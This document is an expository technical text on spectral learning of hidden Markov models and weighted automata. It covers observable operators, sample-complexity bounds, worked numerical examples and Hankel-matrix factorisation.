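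Sufficient conditions for identifiability, such as the rank condition, remain useful because they are quick to check. A model that fails them may still be identifiable, and a fast test that settles every case is unlikely to exist. The hardness proofs use families with fixed or shared entries and concern the identifiability of individual HMMs. But learning theorems often need only generic identifiability, which allows exceptions on a lower-dimensional set of parameters. Zubia and Jansen give an upper bound on the complexity of deciding whether generic identifiability holds, but leave the hardness of that problem open.

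## Learning a hidden Markov model from pairs and triples of symbols

If an HMM satisfies the rank condition, a learner can predict its output from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. The algorithm that Hsu and colleagues released as a preprint in 2008 needs only these frequencies, one singular value decomposition and some matrix multiplications. It returns a model that assigns a probability to a string of any length.

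### The algorithm

The learner receives the number of hidden states $m$ and $N$ independent triples $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$, each from the start of a separate sequence. From the triples it estimates

$$[P_1]_i=\Pr[x_1=i],\quad [P_{21}]_{ij}=\Pr[x_2=i,\,x_1=j],\quad [P_{3x1}]_{ij}=\Pr[x_3=i,\,x_2=x,\,x_1=j].$$

There is one matrix $P_{3x1}$ for each symbol $x$ that can stand in the middle. The learner then computes the singular value decomposition of $P_{21}$. It takes the left singular vectors (the unit-length columns of the decomposition) that belong to the $m$ largest singular values, and places them side by side in an $n\times m$ matrix $U$. The model consists of two vectors and $n$ small matrices:

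$$b_1=U^\top P_1,\qquad b_\infty=(P_{21}^\top U)^+P_1,\qquad B_x=(U^\top P_{3x1})(U^\top P_{21})^+,$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse. To find the probability of a string, the learner multiplies:

$$\widehat{\Pr}[x_1,\dots,x_t]=b_\infty^\top B_{x_t}\cdots B_{x_1}b_1.$$

For step-by-step prediction it keeps a vector $b_t$. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $x$ is $b_\infty^\top B_x b_t$, and after seeing $x_t$ the learner updates

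$$b_{t+1}=\frac{B_{x_t}b_t}{b_\infty^\top B_{x_t}b_t}.$$

Apart from counting, most of the training time goes into decomposing one $n\times n$ matrix. Evaluating a string of length $t$ takes on the order of $tm^2$ operations, as the forward algorithm does when $T$ and $O$ are known. If $m$ is unknown, Hsu and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held back from training.

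### Why pairs and triples are enough

The first two symbols depend on each other only through the first two hidden states. Summing over those states gives

$$\Pr[x_2=i,\,x_1=j]=\sum_{k,l}O_{ik}\,T_{kl}\,\pi_l\,O_{jl},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{21}=O\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top.$$

A triple involves one more hidden state. The second state emits the middle symbol $x$ and then moves on, and the matrix $A_x=T\,\mathrm{diag}(O_{x,1},\dots,O_{x,m})$ describes exactly this step. Therefore

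$$P_{3x1}=O\,A_x\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top.$$

The two formulas differ only by the factor $A_x$, which the algorithm isolates by a kind of division. Write $M=T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top$ for the part they share on the right, so that $U^\top P_{21}=(U^\top O)M$. If $U^\top O$ is invertible, then

$$U^\top P_{3x1}=(U^\top O)A_xM=(U^\top O)A_x(U^\top O)^{-1}\,(U^\top P_{21}).$$

Under the rank condition the $m$ rows of $U^\top P_{21}$ are linearly independent, so multiplying on the right by its pseudoinverse cancels it. What remains is

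$$B_x=(U^\top O)\,A_x\,(U^\top O)^{-1}.$$

So $B_x$ is $A_x$ written in another basis. The same steps give $b_1=(U^\top O)\pi$ and $b_\infty^\top=\mathbf 1^\top(U^\top O)^{-1}$. In the product $b_\infty^\top B_{x_t}\cdots B_{x_1}b_1$, each $(U^\top O)^{-1}$ cancels with the adjacent $U^\top O$, leaving $\mathbf 1^\top A_{x_t}\cdots A_{x_1}\pi$, the exact probability of the string.

Since $P_{21}=OM$ and $M$ has rank $m$, the columns of $P_{21}$ span the same $m$-dimensional space as the columns of $O$. The singular vectors in the columns of $U$ form a basis of that space, so $U^\top O$ is invertible. The recovery is therefore exact when the probabilities are exact, and the only error comes from estimating them from samples.

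### A worked example

Take an HMM with two states and two symbols, 1 and 2:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad O=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Perfect counts would give

$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.62\\0.38\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{21}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4432&0.1768\\0.1768&0.2032\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{311}=\begin{pmatrix}0.325352&0.117848\\0.117848&0.058952\end{pmatrix}.$$

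With as many symbols as states, any invertible $U$ works, and the identity matrix keeps the arithmetic readable. Then $b_1=P_1$, $b_\infty=(1,1)$ and $B_x=P_{3x1}P_{21}^{-1}$, so

$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.77&-0.09\\0.23&0.09\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.04&0.40\\-0.04&0.60\end{pmatrix}.$$

To find the probability of 1,1,1, start from $b_1$ and multiply by $B_1$ three times:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.62\\0.38\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.4432\\0.1768\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.325352\\0.117848\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.239915\\0.085437\end{pmatrix}.$$

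The entries of the last vector sum to 0.325352, which is $\Pr(1,1,1)$ and matches the top left entry of $P_{311}$. The vector's first entry, 0.239915, is the probability of four 1s in a row, although the learner never counted strings of four symbols.

Both matrices contain negative entries, so they can't be tables of probabilities. They still give valid answers for every state that the true model can reach. A belief about the hidden state is a mixture of the two states, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 always lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Within this range $B_1$ and $B_2$ produce only positive numbers. But if the vector were $(0.05,0.95)$, multiplying by $B_1$ would give a first entry of $-0.047$. With estimated matrices the vector can drift outside the valid range, so the algorithm can return a negative probability. Remedies include clipping the predictions and projecting the state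 back into the valid range after each step.

### What the rank condition excludes

Each part of the condition is needed to keep $P_{21}$ at rank $m$. If a state had zero initial probability, it would contribute nothing to the pair counts. If $T$ had lower rank, the next-state distribution for one state would be a combination of those for other states, and the next symbol would not be enough to tell all the present states apart. If $O$ had lower rank, two different beliefs about the state would give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The condition on $O$ also requires at least as many symbols as states.

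The condition also rules out some models in which no state's output distribution is a mixture of the others. Suppose four states emit uniformly from the symbol pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, respectively. None of these distributions is a mixture of the others, but the first two add up to the same vector as the last two, so $O$ has rank 3.

The condition does, however, allow output distributions to overlap heavily. With $O=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.5\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ in the example above, seeing a 1 raises the probability of the first state only from 0.60 to 0.64, but $O$ still has rank 2. Methods that cluster observations by state need far more separation.

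### States made of predictions

The matrices $A_x$ and $B_x$ are called observable operators. Writing string probabilities as products of such matrices goes back to Schützenberger's 1961 work on automata, and Jaeger built observable operator models on the idea in 2000. Like weighted automata, these models do not require their vectors to be beliefs about hidden states. Jaeger also gave a non-iterative learning algorithm, with an analysis for unlimited data. Hsu and colleagues point out that this algorithm assumed the learner already knew a suitable set of "characteristic events", which in effect reveals part of the relation between hidden states and observations. The singular value decomposition removes the need for this knowledge. Control engineers had long used such decompositions of past and future observations to identify linear systems.

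Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed the predictive state representation, a closely related model, in 2001. Its state is a list of probabilities of future observable events, called tests, given what has happened so far. In the worked example, the vector after a single 1 is $(0.4432,0.1768)/0.62=(0.715,0.285)$, and its entries are the probabilities that the next symbol is 1 or 2. For a general $U$, the state is a set of linear combinations of such predictions, and $Ub_t$ recovers the full distribution of the next symbol. The state is also a linear transformation of the usual belief $h_t$, given by $b_t=(U^\top O)h_t$, but the learner doesn't know $O$ and so can't invert the transformation without recovering the parameters.

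An earlier algorithm by Mossel and Roch (2006) used the same rank condition and similar statistics, but also recovered $T$ and $O$. This extra step made it less stable, and it assumed equal numbers of states and symbols. The amount of data it needed grew polynomially with the inverse of the permitted failure probability, whereas the amount needed by the algorithm of Hsu and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of that inverse.

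### How much data is enough for whole strings

Let $\sigma_m(\cdot)$ be the $m$-th largest singular value of a matrix, which is the smallest non-zero one for $O$ and $P_{21}$. Let $n_0(\varepsilon_0)$ be the smallest number of symbols that together account for all but a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the second symbol's probability. Theorem 6 of Hsu and colleagues assumes that the HMM satisfies the rank condition, that the triples are independent and that the learner uses the correct $m$. For any length $t\ge1$ and any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a universal constant $C$ such that

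$$N\ge C\,\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{m}{\sigma_m(O)^2\sigma_m(P_{21})^4}+\frac{m\,n_0(\varepsilon_0)}{\sigma_m(O)^2\sigma_m(P_{21})^2}\right)\log\frac1\delta$$

triples are sufficient for

$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\big|\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_t]-\widehat{\Pr}[x_1,\dots,x_t]\big|\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\varepsilon_0=\sigma_m(O)\sigma_m(P_{21})\,\varepsilon/(4t\sqrt m)$. The sum covers all $n^t$ strings, so the theorem bounds the error of the whole distribution, and not just that of a typical string.

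The factor $t^2$ comes from the way errors build up, which is nearly additive over $t$ steps when the estimates are accurate enough. Multiplying $t$ inaccurate matrices can in general magnify errors exponentially, but the true operators $A_x$ have no negative entries, and their sum over all symbols is $T$, whose columns sum to 1. Applying them to a vector that is already wrong therefore cannot increase the total error, summed over the possible next symbols. The only new error at each step comes from the inaccuracy of the estimated operators. If $\Delta$ is that inaccuracy, summed over symbols, the error after $t$ steps is at most about $(1+\Delta)^t-1$. For $\Delta=0.001$ and 100 steps, this is 0.105, compared with 0.1 if the errors simply added.

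Keeping the total below $\varepsilon$ thus requires $\Delta$ to be of order $\varepsilon/t$. Sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so $N$ must grow as $t^2/\varepsilon^2$. The singular values enter because the learner divides by $U^\top P_{21}$. The proof bounds $\Delta$ by a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt m}{\sigma_m(O)}\left(\frac{\|\widehat P_{21}-P_{21}\|}{\sigma_m(P_{21})^2}+\frac{\sum_x\|\widehat P_{3x1}-P_{3x1}\|}{\sigma_m(P_{21})}\right),$$

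where the hats mark estimates. Squaring the two terms produces the two terms of the theorem.

### How the size of the alphabet matters

The theorem uses $n_0$ in place of the number of symbols $n$, because rare symbols contribute little to the total error. This matters for language, where the symbols may be words. For example, if word frequencies fall off as the inverse square of their rank and $\varepsilon_0=0.00045$ (its value in the worked example for $t=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$), then $n_0$ is about 1,400 however large the vocabulary is.

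The alphabet size $n$ can still affect the bound through the singular values. Suppose one state emits uniformly from the first half of the alphabet and the other from the second half. This model should be easy to learn because every symbol reveals the state, but the columns of $O$ have length $\sqrt{2/n}$, so $\sigma_2(O)^2$ and $\sigma_2(P_{21})$ are both proportional to $1/n$. The first term of the bound then grows as $n^5$.

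*Spectral dimensionality reduction for HMMs* (Foster, Rodu and Ungar, 2012) reduces the number of quantities to estimate. The original algorithm projects the first and third symbols of each triple onto $m$ dimensions but not the middle one, so it estimates about $nm^2$ numbers. Foster and colleagues project the middle symbol too, which reduces the count to about $m^3$. With 10,000 words and 10 states, this is 1,000 numbers instead of a million. The extra projection loses no information, because the columns of $O$ lie in the space that $U$ spans.

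Their theorem bounds the relative error of each string's probability, which is a stronger guarantee than a small total error. Neither $n$ nor $n_0$ appears in the sample size, and one version of the theorem uses conditions that the learner can check on the data. But the theorem assumes that $U$ is known, while in practice the learner must estimate it from the pair counts, which takes as much data as before. The theorem also depends on the smallest entry among the projected moments and the inverse of the pair matrix, which can be close to zero for an unlucky choice of basis. Foster and colleagues suggest rotating and rescaling $U$ to move this entry away from zero.

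### The cost of nearly identical states

If two states behave almost alike, the rank condition holds but the bound becomes very large. The table compares the worked example with the version in which the states' outputs are similar, with the same $T$ and $\pi$ in both. The last row gives the expression in Theorem 6 without the constant $C$ and the logarithm, for strings of length 3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

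| | Distinct outputs | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of symbol 1 in each state | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| $\sigma_2(O)$ | 0.693 | 0.0995 |
| $\sigma_2(P_{21})$ | 0.110 | 0.00237 |
| Expression in the bound | $2.7\times10^7$ | $5.8\times10^{15}$ |

The difference between the two output distributions shrinks by a factor of 7, and the bound grows by a factor of about 200 million. $P_{21}$ contains $O$ twice as a factor, so its smallest singular value falls roughly with the square of the difference. The first term of the bound has the fourth power of this singular value and the square of $\sigma_2(O)$ in its denominator, so it grows roughly as the inverse tenth power of the difference.

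These numbers are upper bounds on the sample size needed, which can be far smaller. For strings of length 3, counting the eight possible strings gives an expected total error of at most $\sqrt{7/N}$, so about 700 triples reduce it to 0.1 in either model. When the outputs are similar, the theorem's expression is $5.8\times10^{15}$, but a one-state model, which has no memory and emits symbol 1 with probability 0.56, already meets the target with a total error of 0.006 on strings of length 3.

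The bound is more useful for long strings. Direct counting needs a sample that grows as $2^t/\varepsilon^2$, which overtakes the theorem's expression for the distinct model at length 25, ignoring the constant. Some of the extra data that the bound requires for similar states is also needed in practice. To detect the second state, the learner must distinguish the second singular value of $P_{21}$ from sampling noise, and the proof requires the error in $P_{21}$ to be at most a third of that value. The typical error is no more than $1/\sqrt N$, so about 750 triples are enough when the outputs are distinct, compared with 1.6 million when they are similar.

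A small singular value also makes the method less tolerant of data that don't come from an HMM. Hsu and colleagues show that their guarantee for strings still holds if the true distribution is close to an HMM, with the mismatch added to the final error. But the mismatch on pairs of symbols must be much smaller than $\sigma_m(P_{21})/2$, which is 0.055 for the distinct model and 0.0012 for the similar one.

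In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Ma and Rodu (2023) derived the approximate distribution of the error in the estimated likelihood for large samples. Unlike a worst-case bound, this distribution describes the typical size of the error, but it gives no guarantee for a particular finite sample.

### Why next-symbol predictions don't deteriorate

The error bound in Theorem 6 grows with the length of the string. But a forecaster usually wants the distribution of the next symbol given all the previous ones, and in that case each new observation helps correct earlier errors. In the worked example, suppose one predictor starts from the correct vector $(0.62,0.38)$ and another from the wrong vector $(0.3,0.7)$. Both use the exact operators and see a run of 1s. The probabilities they give for the next symbol being 1 initially differ by 0.32. After one, two and three observations, they differ by 0.15,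 0.03 and 0.006.

Theorem 7 of Hsu and colleagues turns this into a bound that holds at every time $t$. It keeps the assumptions of Theorem 6 and adds that every entry of every $A_x$ is at least some $\alpha>0$. In other words, every state can emit every symbol and then move to every state. The theorem also uses the "value of observation",

$$\gamma=\min_{\|v\|_1=1}\|Ov\|_1,$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If two beliefs differ by some amount, the predictions they imply for the next symbol differ by at least $\gamma$ times that amount. The rank condition guarantees that $\gamma$ is positive. With

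$$N\ge C\left[\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2\alpha^2}+\frac{(\log(2/\alpha))^4}{\varepsilon^4\alpha^2\gamma^4}\right)\frac{m}{\sigma_m(O)^2\sigma_m(P_{21})^4}+\frac{m\,n_0(\varepsilon_0)}{\varepsilon^2\sigma_m(O)^2\sigma_m(P_{21})^2}\right]\log\frac1\delta$$

independent triples, the learned model satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $t$,

$$\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{\Pr[x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}]}{\widehat{\Pr}[x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}]}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

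Here $\varepsilon_0$ is as in Theorem 6 but without the factor $t$. The quantity on the left is the relative entropy, or KL divergence. It penalises a model heavily for giving a very small probability to something that happens. The expectation is over histories, so the prediction after a rare history can still be poor.

The proof follows the relative entropy $D_t$ between the true belief about the hidden state and the belief that the learned model implies. It shows that

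$$D_{t+1}\le D_t-\frac{\gamma^2}{2(\ln(2/\alpha))^2}\,D_t^2+r,$$

where $r$ is the error that the imperfect operators add at each step. The negative term is the correction. A wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and on average the next symbol counts against it when the learner updates. Because the correction grows with $D_t^2$ while $r$ stays fixed, the error stops growing once the two are equal, at a level proportional to $\sqrt r$. Halving that level requires a quarter of the error per step and hence 16 times the data, which is why $\varepsilon^4$ appears in the bound.

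The positivity assumption excludes many applied HMMs, which forbid some transitions on purpose and so have $\alpha=0$. A large alphabet also makes $\alpha$ small. The entries in any given column of the matrices $A_x$ sum to 1 over all $n$ symbols, so $\alpha$ is at most $1/(mn)$. With 10 states and 10,000 words, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is at least $10^{10}$. Even in the small worked example, where $\alpha=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.64$, the expression without its constant and logarithm is about $2\times10^{15}$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Hsu and colleagues mention that the assumption can be relaxed somewhat, but they do not do so.

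### Longer windows

When there are fewer symbols than states, a single symbol cannot separate all the states, but a few consecutive symbols may. For example, two states with the same emission probabilities but different successors have different distributions over pairs of consecutive symbols.

Hsu and colleagues propose treating overlapping tuples of symbols as single observations. Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon (2009), in *Reduced-Rank Hidden Markov Models*, point out that the learner then needs one operator for every tuple, and the number of tuples grows exponentially with their length. They also note that, because neighbouring tuples share symbols, the pair matrix no longer factors through $T$ and its rank no longer equals that of the HMM.

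Siddiqi and colleagues instead index the rows by the next few symbols and the columns by the previous few, with no overlap, and keep a single symbol in the middle of each triple. This makes the tables larger, but each symbol still has one operator, and the rank of the pair matrix still cannot exceed that of $T$. In a test with three states and two symbols, which violates the original condition, windows of two symbols were enough for the estimated eigenvalues of $T$ to approach the true ones.

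A window of $w$ symbols gives a table with $n^w$ rows, so long windows spread the data over many cells. Long windows also don't help with noisy parity. Foster and colleagues note that the smallest singular value for such problems is zero or close to it, which makes the bound useless.

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is an HMM whose transitions depend on an agent's actions. According to *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026), the standard spectral methods for POMDPs also require at least as many possible observations as states. A 2026 extension that uses predictive states covers some models with fewer observations, but it guarantees only convergence with unlimited data.

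### Many states with simple dynamics

Siddiqi and colleagues also dropped the requirement that $T$ have full rank. Suppose $T=RS$, where $R$ has $k$ columns, $S$ has $k$ rows and $k<m$. The future then depends on the belief only through $k$ numbers, and the operators shrink to the $k\times k$ matrices $W_x=S\,\mathrm{diag}(O_{x,1},\dots,O_{x,m})\,R$. The learning algorithm is the same except that it keeps $k$ singular vectors instead of $m$.

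Their sample bound has the same form as Theorem 6, with $k$ replacing $m$ and $\sigma_k(OR)$ replacing $\sigma_m(O)$, so it does not depend on the number of hidden states. The bound holds if $\pi$ is positive and lies in the column space of $R$, the relevant products of $R$, $S$, $O$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\pi)$ have rank at least $k$, and the entries of $R$ are suitably scaled.

A mixture of independent draws is the extreme case, with $k=1$. The algorithm then learns only the overall symbol frequencies, which are sufficient for prediction but give no information about the individual components.

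An HMM with many states but rank $k$ can make predictions that an HMM with $k$ states cannot. In an HMM with three states, every prediction is a mixture of three distributions, so the possible predictions form a triangle. Siddiqi and colleagues construct an HMM with ten states and rank 3 whose predictions fill a ten-sided polygon, but its state vector still has only three entries. The algorithm is consistent for predictive state representations in general, which include models that no finite HMM can express, but the finite-sample bound covers only reduced-rank HMMs.

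They tested the difference on a video of a clock pendulum. A 10-state HMM trained with EM produced clear frames but jerky motion. A 10-dimensional linear dynamical system produced smooth motion, but its frames soon showed several superimposed pendulums. A reduced-rank model of rank 10 avoided both faults. On a video from a mobile robot, the linear system predicted well over short horizons and the HMM over longer ones, while the reduced-rank model matched or beat both up to 100 frames ahead. These are only two videos, and the HMMs, unlike the reduced-rank model, had to round each frame to one of a fixed set of examples.

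### Observations that are not symbols

Frames of video are vectors of real numbers, so the learner cannot count exact repetitions. Siddiqi and colleagues replace counts with kernel weights. They choose a set of reference points and describe each observation by its similarity to every point, scaled so that the similarities sum to 1. Averages of products of these vectors replace $P_1$, $P_{21}$ and $P_{3x1}$. To update the state, the learner blends the reference points' operators in proportion to each point's similarity to the new observation. The sample bound carries over to predictions about the similarity vectors, but Siddiqi and colleagues had no result connecting this bound to the probabilities of the raw observations. In 2010 Song and others removed the fixed list of reference points by representing probability distributions as points in a space of functions defined by the kernel.

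A simpler option is to sort real values into bins. Mattfeld (2018), in *Implementing spectral methods for hidden Markov models with real-valued emissions*, set the bin boundaries at quantiles of the data, so that each bin receives a similar number of observations. In experiments on synthetic data, Mattfeld found that spectral methods needed much less computation and data than Baum–Welch but became unstable with large observation spaces. The tested versions recover $T$ and $O$, a step that Hsu and colleagues consider unstable, so the results are weaker evidence about the basic prediction algorithm.

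### Learning from one long sequence

When the triples come from one long sequence, the usual argument uses only triples far enough apart to be almost independent. The required spacing depends on the second-largest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ of $T$, which measures how quickly the dependence between the chain's states decays over time.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this argument to extend Theorem 7 in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. They split the sequence into blocks, take one triple from the same position in each block, and show that the resulting averages are close to those from independent sequences. The required length is larger than the number of independent triples by a factor of order $1/(1-\lambda_2)$. This factor is 2 in the worked example, where $\lambda_2=0.5$, and about 100 for a chain with $\lambda_2=0.99$. Their theorem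 also requires every entry of every $A_x$ to be positive. The informal statement of the bound does not show how the bound depends on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

Dai and colleagues also compared the methods in practice. In one representative setting, with eight states and eight symbols, the spectral method approached the best possible predictions as the sequence grew, within the 2,048 symbols they tested. This is another sign that the bounds are loose. The entries of $P_{21}$ sum to 1, so its smallest singular value is at most $1/m$, and the expression in Theorem 6 is at least $m^5t^2/\varepsilon^2$. For eight states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is more than 3 million, even for strings of length 1.

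On short sequences, however, the spectral method's state updates were numerically unstable. Baum–Welch converged slowly and often unreliably, even when given the correct number of states. A pre-trained language model, given the sequence as a prompt and no further training, was the most accurate learner in this comparison.

Dai and colleagues suggested that such a language model might be doing something like spectral learning, since its accuracy also improved with longer sequences and faster forgetting. A follow-up by the same group, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested the idea on 12 language models and 75 HMMs. It proves that a transformer, the architecture of these models, can run the spectral algorithm within a prompt, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. But no single algorithm matched the models' predictions on every HMM. When the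 group trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on a single HMM, the transformer learned a linear predictor that uses the last few symbols and has no recursively updated state.

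## Learning weighted automata and linear second-order recurrent networks

The table of symbol pairs that the HMM algorithm decomposes is part of an infinite table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Such a table exists for any function on strings, whether or not its values are probabilities. The rank of the infinite table equals the number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute the function, and a finite part of the table is enough to construct that automaton.

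### The rank of the Hankel matrix

For a function $f$ on strings, the Hankel matrix $H_f$ has the entry $f(uv)$ in row $u$ and column $v$. The value of a string of length $k$ appears in $k+1$ cells, one for each way of cutting the string in two. If $f$ counts the letter *a*, the corner whose rows and columns are the empty string, *a* and *aa* is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\1&2&3\\2&3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

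The third row is twice the second minus the first. Every other row of the infinite table is also a combination of the first two, so the rank is 2.

Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that a weighted automaton can compute $f$ if and only if $H_f$ has finite rank, and that the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank. Balle and Mohri give a full proof.

Suppose first that an automaton with $m$ states computes $f$. Then

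$$f(uv)=(\alpha^\top A_u)(A_v\beta),$$

where $A_u$ is the product of the matrices for the symbols of $u$. The first factor is a row of $m$ numbers that depends only on the beginning, and the second is a column of $m$ numbers that depends only on the ending. $H_f$ is therefore a product of a matrix with $m$ columns and a matrix with $m$ rows, so its rank is at most $m$.

For the other half, suppose the rank is $m$, and pick endings $v_1,\dots,v_m$ whose columns form a basis for all the columns. The column of the empty ending is a combination of these, with coefficients $\beta_i$. For each symbol $\sigma$, the column of the ending $\sigma v_i$ is also a combination of them, and its coefficients form column $i$ of a matrix $A_\sigma$:

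$$f(u\sigma v_i)=\sum_j (A_\sigma)_{ji}\,f(uv_j)\quad\text{for every } u.$$

With $\alpha_j=f(v_j)$, these numbers define an automaton with $m$ states. To see that it computes $f$, consider the string $x_1x_2$, whose value is $\sum_i\beta_i f(x_1x_2v_i)$. We use the equation above to replace each ending $x_2v_i$ with a combination of basis endings, which introduces the matrix $A_{x_2}$ and leaves only $x_1$ in front. A second replacement introduces $A_{x_1}$ and gives $\alpha^\top A_{x_1}A_{x_2}\beta$. Longer strings work the same way.

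Some simple functions have infinite rank. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) gives the example of the function that equals 1 on strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and 0 on all others. In its Hankel matrix, the rows *a*, *aa*, *aaa*, ... and the columns *b*, *bb*, *bbb*, ... form an infinite identity matrix, so no weighted automaton computes this function.

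For a known automaton, one can find the rank without examining the infinite table. Starting from $\alpha^\top$, one multiplies each kept vector by every $A_\sigma$ and keeps any product that is not a linear combination of the vectors already kept. Rewriting the automaton in terms of these vectors removes the directions that no string can reach. Running the same procedure backwards from $\beta$ removes the directions that never affect the output. The result is a smallest automaton for the same function, and its number of states is the rank. The computation takes on the order of $nm^3$ operations for $n$ symbols and $m$ original states.

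### From a finite block to an automaton

The proof needs only finitely many cells of the table, which leads to a learning algorithm:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, each including the empty string.
2. Fill in the block $H$ with the values $f(uv)$ and, for each symbol $\sigma$, a block $H_\sigma$ with the values $f(u\sigma v)$. Let $h_P$ be the vector of values $f(u)$ for the prefixes and $h_S$ the vector of values $f(v)$ for the suffixes.
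3. Factor $H=FG$, where $F$ has $m$ columns, $G$ has $m$ rows and $m$ is the rank of $H$.
4. Solve for the automaton: $\alpha^\top=h_S^\top G^+$, $\beta=F^+h_P$ and $A_\sigma=F^+H_\sigma G^+$.

If the block has the same rank as the whole of $H_f$, the resulting automaton computes $f$ on every string. *Spectral learning of weighted automata* (Balle, Carreras and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof. A smallest automaton for $f$, with matrices $A^*_\sigma$, gives the factorisations $H=F^*G^*$ and $H_\sigma=F^*A^*_\sigma G^*$. Any other factorisation of $H$ of rank $m$ has the form $F=F^*Q$ and $G=Q^{-1}G^*$ for some invertible $Q$. Step 4 then gives $A_\sigma=Q^{-1}A^*_\sigma Q$, and $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel when the matrices are multiplied along a string. All smallest automata for $f$ are therefore the same up to a change of basis.

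For the function that counts *a*'s in strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, take the empty string and *a* as both prefixes and suffixes. Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_b=H.$$

The simplest factorisation is $F=H$ with $G$ the identity. The inverse of $H$ is $\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, which gives

$$A_a=H^{-1}H_a=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_b=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha=(0,1),\qquad \beta=(1,0).$$

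On the string *aa*, the state goes from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ to $(2,3)$, and the product of the final state with $\beta$ is 2, the correct value. The learner used the values of eight strings of at most three letters, and the automaton is correct on strings of any length.

After any string, the state consists of the string's value and its value with one more *a* appended. The state is therefore a list of predictions, as it was for HMMs. The usual counter has state $(1,c)$ after $c$ *a*'s, and multiplying that state by $Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ gives this automaton's state, $(c,c+1)$.

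The spectral version of the algorithm factors the block with a singular value decomposition, setting $F=HV$ and $G=V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors for the $m$ largest singular values. The algorithm of Hsu and colleagues has the same structure. In their algorithm, $f(x)$ is the probability that a sequence begins with $x$, the prefixes and suffixes are single symbols, and $P_{21}$ and $P_{3x1}$ are the transposes of $H$ and $H_x$.

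### Choosing the prefixes, the suffixes and the rank

A poor choice of prefixes and suffixes can leave $H$ with no information about the function. If the prefixes and suffixes in the counting example were the empty string and *b*, every entry of $H$ would be 0, and the learner would return the zero function.

A function of rank $m$ always has a full-rank block with only $m$ prefixes and $m$ suffixes. Balle and Mohri show that one can choose these strings so that each has fewer than $m$ symbols. Using all strings shorter than $m$ as prefixes and suffixes therefore always gives a full-rank block, but this is rarely practical. With ten states, there are 1,023 such strings over two symbols and about $8\times10^{14}$ over 45 symbols, even though ten well-chosen prefixes and ten well-chosen suffixes would be enough.

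Balle and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the prefixes and suffixes that define the block. One is to take all strings up to some short length. Another is to take every prefix and suffix that occurs in the sample, but then the block keeps growing with the data. A greedy method from 2005 adds one prefix at a time, but each addition takes time exponential in the number of states. Balle and colleagues use the most frequent strings in the sample. They justify this with an earlier result that randomly sampled strings form a block of full rank with high probability if the sample is large enough. In 2013 they considered it an open problem to find the best block for a given sample efficiently.

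They tested the choice on sequences of part-of-speech tags from about 40,000 English sentences. A bigram model, which uses only the previous tag, had a 66.6% error rate in predicting the next tag from a set of 12. Spectral learning with six to eight states did slightly better when single tags served as prefixes and suffixes. Using frequent sequences of up to four tags reduced the error considerably further.

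The learner must also choose the number of states, because noise gives almost any block full rank. In the $3\times3$ corner of the counting table, the singular values are 6.87, 0.87 and 0. If the learner records the value of *aa* as 2.1 instead of 2, they become 6.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The drop from 0.95 to 0.10 suggests that the true rank is 2, and a truncated decomposition discards the smallest value. With small samples the drop is often unclear, so learners usually choose the number of states by cross-validation, as for HMMs.

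If the learner uses the correct rank and the block has full rank, small errors in the block's entries cause proportionally small errors in the automaton. Balle and Mohri state this result for errors tending to zero. As with HMMs, the constant of proportionality grows as the smallest non-zero singular value shrinks.

### Estimating the block from sampled strings

If $f$ is a probability distribution over strings, the learner can estimate each entry by counting how often the joined string occurs in a sample. But long strings rarely repeat. The sentences in the tagging experiment averaged 24 tags, so whole-string frequencies would be almost useless.

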